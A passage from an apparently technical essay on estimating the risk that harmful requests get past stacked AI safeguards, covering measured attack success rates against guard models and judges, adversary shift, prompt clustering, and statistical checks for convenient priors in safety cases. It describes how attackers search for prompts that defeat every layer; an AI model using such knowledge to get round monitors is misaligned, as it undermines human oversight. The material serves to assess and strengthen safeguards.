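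The results for assembled stacks are the most worrying for a safety case. Each of the six safeguards other than the guard model let through between 65% and 75% of the attacks on Vicuna. Multiplying their miss rates, which assumes independence, gives a system risk of about 14%. Counting the behaviours that got past all six in separate tests, which allows for dependence, gives 47%. When attackers faced the six safeguards together, they succeeded 57% of the time. On Llama-2, the estimate from separate tests was 1.3%, but the assembled stack let through 6.3%, almost five times as much. Estimates from separate tests were too low in every comparison with enough successful attacks to be informative.

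A good estimate of q from a fixed set of prompts could still be too low for attacks on the whole stack. Attackers who face the whole stack can search for prompts that defeat every layer, and one layer can change the input to the next. Testers would have to measure q on attacks aimed at the assembled stack, and a prior based on anything else should allow for a higher value.

### When the adversary changes

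The first adversary got past the guard model in 3% of its attempts on Vicuna, by far the lowest rate among the seven safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second adversary with about a thirtieth of the search budget. It got past the guard model in 19% of attempts and the other six safeguards in 7% to 24%, which was much less often than the first adversary had beaten those six. Most of the guard model's advantage therefore disappeared.

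More data from the first adversary wouldn't have revealed this. The guard model missed 9 of 300 attempts, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.6% for its miss rate. Further attempts by the same adversary would have narrowed the interval around 3% and made a miss rate of 19% look impossible. The interval correctly measured the sampling error against one adversary, but the analyst needed to know the miss rate against another.

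The measured dependence also fell. For pairs without the guard model, the correlations for shared behaviours ran from 0.49 to 0.65 under the first adversary and from 0.03 to 0.33 under the second, while the control fell from 0.62 to 0.30. Under both adversaries the pairs were indistinguishable from the control, so the main conclusion held, but a tight prior on phi around 0.6 would have been badly wrong. The paper argues that a figure for the diversity of a stack is meaningless unless it is reported with the adversary and target model that produced it. I think this is right, and it applies equally to a prior based on such a figure.

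### Strong layers and repeated prompts

These studies could measure joint misses because their layers were weak. The guard model, the one strong safeguard, blocked 786 of the 800 shared prompts, which left at most 14 informative failures when it was the first layer. On Llama-2, the full stack of seven let nothing through in 300 attempts. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound on its system risk is 1%, so the result is consistent with a risk of 1 in 10,000 and with a risk of 90 in 10,000. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, finding a way to measure dependence that stays informative when the safeguards work is an open problem.

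Treating the weaker layer as the first doesn't solve this, because it produces more informative failures but no more joint misses. Developers also can't assume that results for weak layers apply to strong ones. The requests that defeat a very good layer may be unusual, and there is no good evidence on whether they also tend to defeat the next layer.

Even a fair number of informative failures can provide less evidence than their count suggests, because test prompts often resemble one another. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, examined 15 sets of test prompts, including several used for safety testing, and found clusters of similar prompts in all of them. They also analysed how two small language models responded to four sets of adversarial prompts. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples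 by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

Their correction groups prompts by similarity of meaning and assumes that all the prompts in a group have the same success rate. The number of groups has its own prior, which the data update. The overall success rate is the average over groups, so 20 versions of one prompt count no more than a single unusual one. On one set, this lowered the estimated attack success rate against one model from 31% to 26%. Across the four sets, it reduced the average prediction error by between 4% and 73%.

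The corrected intervals are sometimes narrower than the originals, which is surprising for a method that reduces the effective sample size. For the set just mentioned, the interval shrank from 22–40% to 24–28%. The method averages over the groups in the benchmark, and the researchers ran each prompt 25 times, so they knew the success rate within each group quite precisely. The interval leaves out uncertainty about groups outside the benchmark. A safety case has to allow for that uncertainty, since attackers can use new kinds of prompts.

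Nobody has estimated how strongly Yang's 75 informative failures cluster, but the range from Llewellyn and colleagues, 1.3 to 5.6, shows how much clustering could matter. Dividing the counts by 1.3 hardly changes anything. Dividing them by 5.6 leaves the equivalent of about 13 informative failures and 1.3 joint misses for the rules and Opus. The posterior mean of q is then 14.6% under the uniform prior and 5.8% under Beta(0.1, 9.9), and the ratio between them rises from 1.2 to 2.5. For Haiku and Opus, the two estimates become 49% and 26%. With this much clustering, much of the difference between the priors' estimates would remain, although the data had seemed to settle it.

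### Discounting borrowed data with a power prior

An analyst who finds someone else's results relevant but not fully comparable can give them partial weight. The standard tool is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, developed for studies that follow similar earlier ones, such as clinical trials. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a0 between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by an initial prior:

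prior for q ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^a0 × initial prior.

Setting a0 to 1 counts the old data in full, and setting it to 0 ignores them. For yes-or-no data, the result has a simple form, given in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*. If the initial prior is Beta(a, b) and the old data contain k joint misses among n informative failures, the power prior is

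Beta(a + a0 × k, b + a0 × (n − k)).

Each old observation therefore counts as a fraction a0 of a new one.

Suppose a developer has its own rule layer and AI judge, with miss rates similar to those in Yang's test. It starts from a uniform prior and gives Yang's result for the rules and Opus, 7 joint misses in 75, a weight of 0.2. This adds 1.4 joint misses and 13.6 stops, so the prior becomes Beta(2.4, 14.6), with a mean of 14.1%. The developer then finds 20 informative failures in its own stack. The table shows the posterior mean of q for two possible results:

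| Weight a0 on Yang's data | Prior mean of q | Weight of the prior in observations | Posterior mean, 0 joint misses in 20 | Posterior mean, 6 joint misses in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 2 | 4.5% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 14.1% | 17 | 6.5% | 22.7% |
| 0.5 | 11.4% | 39.5 | 7.6% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 10.4% | 77 | 8.2% | 14.4% |

When the 75 borrowed observations count at full weight, the developer's own tests have little effect on the estimate. Six joint misses in 20 tests is a rate of 30%, yet the estimate rises only from 10.4% to 14.4%, because the borrowed observations outnumber the new ones. At a weight of 0.2, it rises to 22.7%. If the developer's layers are worse than Yang's, the discount lets the estimate reflect that after fewer tests.

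Discounting reduces the number of borrowed observations but leaves their proportions unchanged, so it can't correct data that measure the wrong thing. If the developer's judge misses only 1% of harmful actions, a rate of 7 in 75 is far too high for an independent pair, whatever weight the data get. If the real attackers resemble the second adversary more than the first, results from the first may be too low at any weight. The analyst has to adjust the data for known differences first, then use a0 for the doubts that remain. If the developer has run no joint tests of its own, a small a0 makes the result depend mostly on the initial prior.

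Choosing the weight is the hard part, and *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* calls this the main criticism of the power prior. The choice can decide the conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen reanalysed an AIDS trial with 183 patients, using data from an earlier trial with 823. The 95% interval for the treatment effect included zero when the earlier trial had an average weight of 0.02, but narrowly excluded zero when the average weight was 0.53. They found that moderate changes in the weight made little difference, but advise against relying on a single setting.

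They also allow a separate weight for each old data set, which suits Yang's three collections. If a developer's agent mostly manages cloud infrastructure, an analyst might give the external collection a weight of 0.5 and the other two 0.1. With a uniform initial prior, the mean of q for the rules and Opus would then be 7.5%. If the agent mostly does tasks like those in the other two collections, the analyst might reverse the weights, and the mean would be 19.4%. Each choice is reasonable for its agent. But an analyst who wanted a low figure could describe the agent as a cloud tool and more than halve the estimate using the same 75 observations.

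## Whether sensitivity checks can expose a convenient prior

An analyst who calls an agent a cloud tool to lower its estimated risk has chosen a convenient prior, one whose main effect is to produce the conclusion the analyst wanted. An audit of the test data wouldn't catch this, because the data are genuine. The usual remedy is a sensitivity check, in which the analyst changes the prior and reports how much the estimate changes. But the check covers only the changes the analyst tries, and a developer who wants a low estimate may choose changes that barely affect it.

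### How a prior can deliver a wanted figure

Suppose two layers each miss 1% of harmful requests, and a regulator accepts a risk of at most 2 in 10,000 that a harmful request gets past both. The expected value of q, the rate at which the second layer misses harmful requests that the first has missed, must then be 2% or less. Testers find 20 harmful requests that the first layer misses, and the second layer stops all of them.

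| Prior on q | Prior mean of q | Weight in observations | Expected system risk per 10,000 after 20 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 50% | 2 | 4.5 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 10 | 3.3 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 100 | 0.83 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 1 | 0.48 |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 10 | 0.33 |

The last three priors meet the limit. A reviewer would probably question Beta(1, 99), which assumes a low mean and gives it the weight of 100 imaginary observations. The problem with Beta(0.1, 0.9) is harder to spot. It has the same mean as Beta(1, 9) and a tenth of the weight, so a developer could present it as the more modest choice. But its risk estimate is a seventh of the one from Beta(1, 9), because it adds only a tenth of an imaginary joint miss and the tests found no real ones.

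A developer can also get a low risk estimate through modeling choices other than the prior. With the same rank correlation, a Gumbel copula can give less than a seventh of the risk that a Clayton copula gives. Leaving out a common cause of failure also lowers the estimate. Suppose all the test prompts are in English, and there is a 10% chance that 1 in 1,000 harmful requests uses a language that defeats both layers. That possibility adds about 1 in 10,000 to the expected system risk, which is half the regulator's limit. An analyst who gives it no weight leaves that risk out of the estimate, and tests with English prompts can't correct the omission.

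An analyst acting in good faith might try several defensible priors and stop at the first one that passes. Evans (2019), in *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning*, accepts that statisticians choose their models and priors in most problems, and that these choices can bias the answer. He thinks this is tolerable as long as someone can measure and control the bias.

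### Contaminating the stated prior

One long-established check assumes that the stated prior is mostly right. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, study the class of priors

(1 − e) × stated prior + e × any other prior,

where e is the amount of error that the analyst considers possible. With e at 0.1, the analyst keeps nine-tenths of the stated prior and lets the remaining tenth be anything at all. The check reports the highest and lowest answers in the class.

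This check is very lenient on Beta(0.1, 9.9) after 20 stops. The posterior mean of q is 0.33% under the stated prior. The highest posterior mean in the class is 0.53% when e is 0.1 and 1.7% when e is 0.5, so even an analyst who thinks the prior is as likely to be wrong as right would report a system risk below 2 in 10,000. The contamination has to reach 56% before the claim can fail, and 63% before the highest posterior mean matches the 2.4% from the Jeffreys prior.

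This happens because Bayes' rule reduces the weight of the contamination when it makes the test results less likely than the stated prior does. With e at 0.1, the most damaging choice is to put the whole tenth on a q of about 5%. A layer with that q would stop 20 requests in a row only about a third of the time, whereas the probability of that result under the stated prior was 89%. The clean record therefore cuts the weight of the contamination from 10% to about 4%. A larger q would do more damage at the same weight, but the test results would reduce its weight even further.

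A sensitivity check centred on a convenient prior produces a convenient range. With e at 0.1, the expected system risk lies between 0.30 and 0.53 in 10,000 for a class centred on Beta(0.1, 9.9), and between 1.4 and 5.8 in 10,000 for a class centred on the uniform prior. Two analysts could therefore each report a robust result from the same data, even though their ranges do not overlap.

Contaminating the prior reveals more when the claim concerns a bad outcome rather than an average. Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), the posterior probability that q exceeds 10% is 0.14%. With e at 0.1, it can reach 1.6%, more than ten times as high. A regulator who worries about rare disasters should ask for the range of this probability as well as the range of means.

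Berger and Berliner also consider narrower classes, such as those that allow only contaminations with a single peak. These exclude absurd priors, but they don't help here because a narrower class can't produce a wider range. They also propose running the analysis with the prior in the class that makes the observed data most probable. If the record contains no joint misses, that prior puts all the contamination on a q of exactly zero, so a convenient prior becomes more convenient. The expected risk falls from 0.33 to 0.30 in 10,000 with e at 0.1, and to 0.16 with e at 0.5.

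*Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) lists Berger's criteria for a good class of priors. The class should be easy to elicit and interpret, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the uncertainty about the prior, and extensible to problems with more parameters. A class centred on a convenient prior can meet all of these criteria except being large enough.

### Comparing the prior with the test results

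A prior on q implies a probability for every possible test result, so an assessor can check whether those probabilities are believable before anyone runs a test. Beta(0.1, 9.9) gives an implausibly high 78% chance that the second layer will stop 100 informative failures in a row, although independent layers would do this only 37% of the time. Engineers who wouldn't bet at those odds shouldn't use the prior. The check is easy, but it depends on someone being willing to call the prediction implausible, and a developer's own engineers may not be.

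*Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) gives a more formal test to run after the results arrive. Its P-value is the probability, under the prior, of a result no more probable than the one observed. In one example, the prior is Beta(5, 20), which favours success rates around 20%, and there are 10 trials. Nine successes give a P-value of about 0.0001, a clear conflict, while one success gives 0.74.

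On a clean record, this test can flag only pessimistic priors, so it can't detect a convenient one. After 20 stops, the P-value under Beta(0.1, 9.9) is 1, because that prior makes a clean record the most probable result. Under Beta(5, 5) the P-value is 0.002, even though that prior's mean of 50% is close to the q of 49% estimated from Yang's results for the Haiku and Opus judges.

Joint misses can expose a convenient prior, but one may not be enough. Under a Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior, one joint miss in 20 gives a P-value of 0.11 and two give 0.046. At the customary 5% threshold, an assessor would therefore need two joint misses, ten times as many as the prior led the developer to expect. The sets of Beta priors in Walter, Aslett and Coolen (2016), *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors*, have the same limitation, because their ranges widen only when the data and the prior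 disagree.

Conflict tests are more useful for borrowed data, where the analyst can check one source against the others. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, check seven trials of corticosteroids for COVID-19 this way. They subtract each trial from the pooled result, treat what remains as a prior, and test whether the omitted trial conflicts with it. The P-values range from 0.05 to 0.79, which they interpret as a lack of strong conflict.

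The same subtraction on Yang's three collections of agent actions gives a different answer. For the rules and the Opus judge, the pooled posterior from a uniform prior is Beta(8, 69). Removing the independent collection, in which Opus missed 6 of the 21 actions that the rules missed, leaves Beta(2, 54). Under that prior, the chance of a result at least as surprising as 6 in 21 is about 1 in 700. This is strong evidence against pooling the three collections into one prior, even after allowing for the choice of the oddest one.

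Assessors should check the statistical model before they check the prior, because no prior can make inferences from a poor model reliable (*Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, 2019). For example, a reassuring P-value for the prior means little if the 20 informative failures are rewordings of a single jailbreak.

### Changing the strength of the prior

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, propose a check that analysts can automate. The check raises the prior to a power α close to 1, which weakens the prior if α is below 1 and strengthens it if α is above 1. It then does the same to the likelihood and compares the effects. Their software reweights the existing results, so the analyst usually doesn't have to refit the model.

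If the posterior is sensitive only to the likelihood, the data dominate. If it is sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood, the prior and the data may conflict. If it is sensitive to the prior and much less so to the likelihood, the data contain too little information. In their example of the last case, a researcher who expects a rate of about 1 in 1,000 collects 100 observations, all negative. This closely resembles a safeguard test that finds no failures.

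For a Beta prior, power-scaling has a simple form:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(αa − α + 1, αb − α + 1).

Power-scaling the prior with α at 0.8 changes Beta(0.1, 9.9) to Beta(0.28, 8.12) and triples the expected system risk after 20 stops from 0.33 to 0.99 in 10,000. With α at 1.25, the first parameter becomes negative and there is no valid posterior. Such large effects from small changes in α should worry any assessor, so power-scaling exposes this convenient prior, which moderate contamination failed to do.

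A developer could avoid the warning by choosing Beta(1, 99). The same two changes then move the estimate only from 0.83 in 10,000 to 1.0 and 0.69, all well within the limit. Power-scaling also has no effect on a flat prior, even though that prior largely determines the answer when there are no joint misses. A prior that gives a common cause zero probability still does so at every power, so the check can't reveal a shared blind spot that the prior rules out.

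Kallioinen and colleagues point out that a clean diagnostic means only that the method found no sensitivity to power-scaling. They designed the diagnostic to catch unintended problems, such as a default prior that is too strong, and they warn against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear. A developer who did that would be using the diagnostic to find a convenient prior that passes it.

### Working backwards from the claim

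All these checks start from the developer's prior. An assessor can instead start from the claim and find the prior at which it fails. I. J. Good suggested this in 1950, as Held and colleagues recount. He imagined a person who correctly guesses a run of random digits, each with a 1 in 10 chance. After 20 correct guesses, anyone whose prior odds on extrasensory perception exceed 1 in 10^20 should think it more likely than not. After three, anyone with prior odds below 1 in 1,000 can still reject it. Believers and sceptics can then see what prior odds they have to defend, without having to agree on them.

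For the safeguard claim, take the family Beta(a, 1), which includes the uniform prior when a is 1. After 20 stops the claim requires

a / (a + 21) ≤ 0.02,

so it holds only if a is below about 0.43. At that value, the prior gives a 14% chance that the layers do better than independence. The corresponding chance is 6% under the Jeffreys prior and 1% under the uniform prior. The regulator can now ask the developer for evidence that the layers compensate for each other, instead of arguing about the parameter a.

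The prior mean above which the claim fails depends on the family of priors. It is 30% with Beta(a, 1) and 5.8% with Beta(a, 9.9). A developer could report the first figure and call the claim robust, so the assessor should choose the family or ask for results from several.

Reverse analysis also works on an omitted common cause. If the developer estimates a risk of 1 in 10,000 from the kinds of request it tested, the limit of 2 in 10,000 allows another 1 in 10,000. A blind spot that covers 1 in 1,000 requests would add that much risk if its probability were about 10%. The developer must therefore explain why it is at least 90% sure that no such blind spot exists. This is probably the best check for common causes, although someone still has to think of the possible blind spot.

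Some statisticians regard reversing Bayes' rule as cheating, because an analyst could use it to find whatever prior gives the desired posterior. Held and colleagues reply that this doesn't have to happen. A developer who finds that a has to be below 0.43 and then adopts 0.4 has misused the method, but an assessor can properly use the same result to ask whether anyone has grounds to believe that a is below 0.43.

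A related check compares the probability of the claim before and after testing. Evans treats data as evidence for a claim only if they raise its probability, and measures the evidence by the ratio of the new probability to the old. Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), the probability that q is at most 2% rises from 88% to 95% after the 20 stops, a ratio of 1.09. Under the uniform prior it rises from 2% to 35%, a ratio of about 17. A safety case that reported only the 95% would look impressive, even though the prior alone gave 88%.

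### Who chooses the priors, and when

A regulator can take the choice of prior away from the developer by publishing a reference set that every safety case must use. If the set consisted of the uniform and Jeffreys priors, the claim in the running example would fail after 20 stops, with expected risks of 4.5 and 2.4 in 10,000 respectively. The developer would know how much evidence the claim needed, because it would pass under the Jeffreys prior with a clean record on 24 informative failures and under both priors with a clean record on 48.

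For a claim that relies on expert knowledge, the regulator could specify how much probability the priors must put on certain ranges of q, as in conservative Bayesian inference. Pericchi calls such a class of priors natural to elicit, but warns that it includes very wild priors. A reference set for q also doesn't test which copula the developer chose for a five-layer stack or which common causes the developer left out.

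Registering the prior before testing is a different kind of protection. The developer gives a dated copy to someone independent, and so can't pick a smaller first parameter after seeing no joint misses. Evans says that strict use of conditional probability requires priors that do not depend on the data. If the prior and the data conflict, he allows the analyst to move to a weaker prior in a sequence that doesn't depend on the observed data. The developer could register that sequence too.

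The test plan should go into the same file. Evans and Moshonov show that the result of the conflict check depends on when the testers planned to stop. With a uniform prior and a fixed number of tests, the P-value is always 1. If the testers instead continue until the first joint miss, and it comes after 20 tests without one, the P-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. The same test results give the same posterior under either plan. A developer who could describe the plan afterwards could therefore choose whether a conflict appeared.

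Registering a prior before testing works poorly against a developer who can guess the result. Independent layers pass 20 tests without a joint miss 82% of the time, so the developer can register a prior that favors it if there are no joint misses, and expect to see none. The developer may also have run private tests first. If the registered analysis fails, the developer can make a small change to one layer, register again and repeat the test. An independent registry would at least keep a record of the earlier attempts.

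### The case against stricter checks

A reviewer who wants to block a deployment can choose an inconvenient prior just as freely. Under the reviewer's Beta(5, 5), the expected system risk after 20 stops is 16.7 in 10,000, and the second layer would need 240 stops in a row to meet the limit. Under Beta(50, 50), which has the same mean, it would need 2,400, which would take about 240,000 harmful test requests. The reviewer could give the prior so much weight that no feasible test would succeed.

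*Measuring and Controlling Bias for Some Bayesian Inferences* (2019) argues that this trade-off is general. A prior can bias an analysis in favour of a hypothesis or against it, and choosing the prior to reduce one bias typically increases the other. The table shows a similar trade-off for three priors. It compares a stack with a q of 1%, which deserves to pass, with one at 4%, which is twice the limit:

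| Prior on q | Stops in a row needed to pass | Chance that the good stack passes | Chance that the bad stack passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.42, 1) | 20 | 82% | 44% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 48 | 62% | 14% |
| Beta(5, 5) | 240 | 9% | Less than 0.01% |

No choice of prior makes both errors rare with so few tests. The paper's remedy is to collect more data, which reduces both biases. With 1,000 informative failures and a uniform prior, a stack passes if it has at most 19 joint misses. The good stack would then pass more than 99% of the time and the bad one less than 1%. But the developer would need about 100,000 harmful requests to get that many failures.

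Assessors can work out these chances before testing starts. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) recommends doing so and concludes that favourable evidence should carry little weight when the bias in favour is large. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a stack is good if a bad stack has a 44% chance of producing one.

A fixed rule against informative priors can also exclude real knowledge. Tian and colleagues report that analysts in many reliability applications need a minimally informative prior because it is easy to defend. They describe 1,703 bearing cages, of which 6 had fractured. The design required that no more than 10% fail within 8,000 hours, but without a prior, the 95% confidence interval for the share failing by then ran from 2.6% to 99.99%. As with the Navy's missiles, engineers' knowledge of how such parts wear could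 narrow the interval.

A safeguard developer may have comparable knowledge, for instance if it trained its second layer on the first layer's misses. Kallioinen and colleagues caution that when a prior expresses real knowledge, a warning from their diagnostic may not justify changing it. Evans and Moshonov say the same about conflict tests, but think readers of the analysis should still know about the conflict.

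The objection about hostile reviewers is a good reason to hold both sides to the same rules. A reviewer who registered Beta(5, 5) in advance would have given 20 stops in a row a probability of about 0.1%, and would have to explain the result. But a clean record can't count against an optimistic prior as it can against a pessimistic one, so when there are no joint misses, the developer should carry more of the burden of justifying its prior from other evidence.

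### What an assessor should be shown

No single check catches every convenient prior. An assessor should ask the developer for:

- the prior expressed as a distribution of system risk, including the probability that the layers do better than independence;
- the date of registration, the stopping rule, the definition of a miss, and every other prior and test that the developer tried;
- the number of informative failures and joint misses, and how testers chose the prompts;
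- the test results that the prior made likely before testing, and any conflict with the actual results;
- the probability of the claim before and after testing;
- the answer under reference priors that someone else chose;
- the prior at which the claim fails, with evidence that the truth is on the favourable side of it;
- each common cause that the model leaves out, and how probable it would have to be to overturn the claim.
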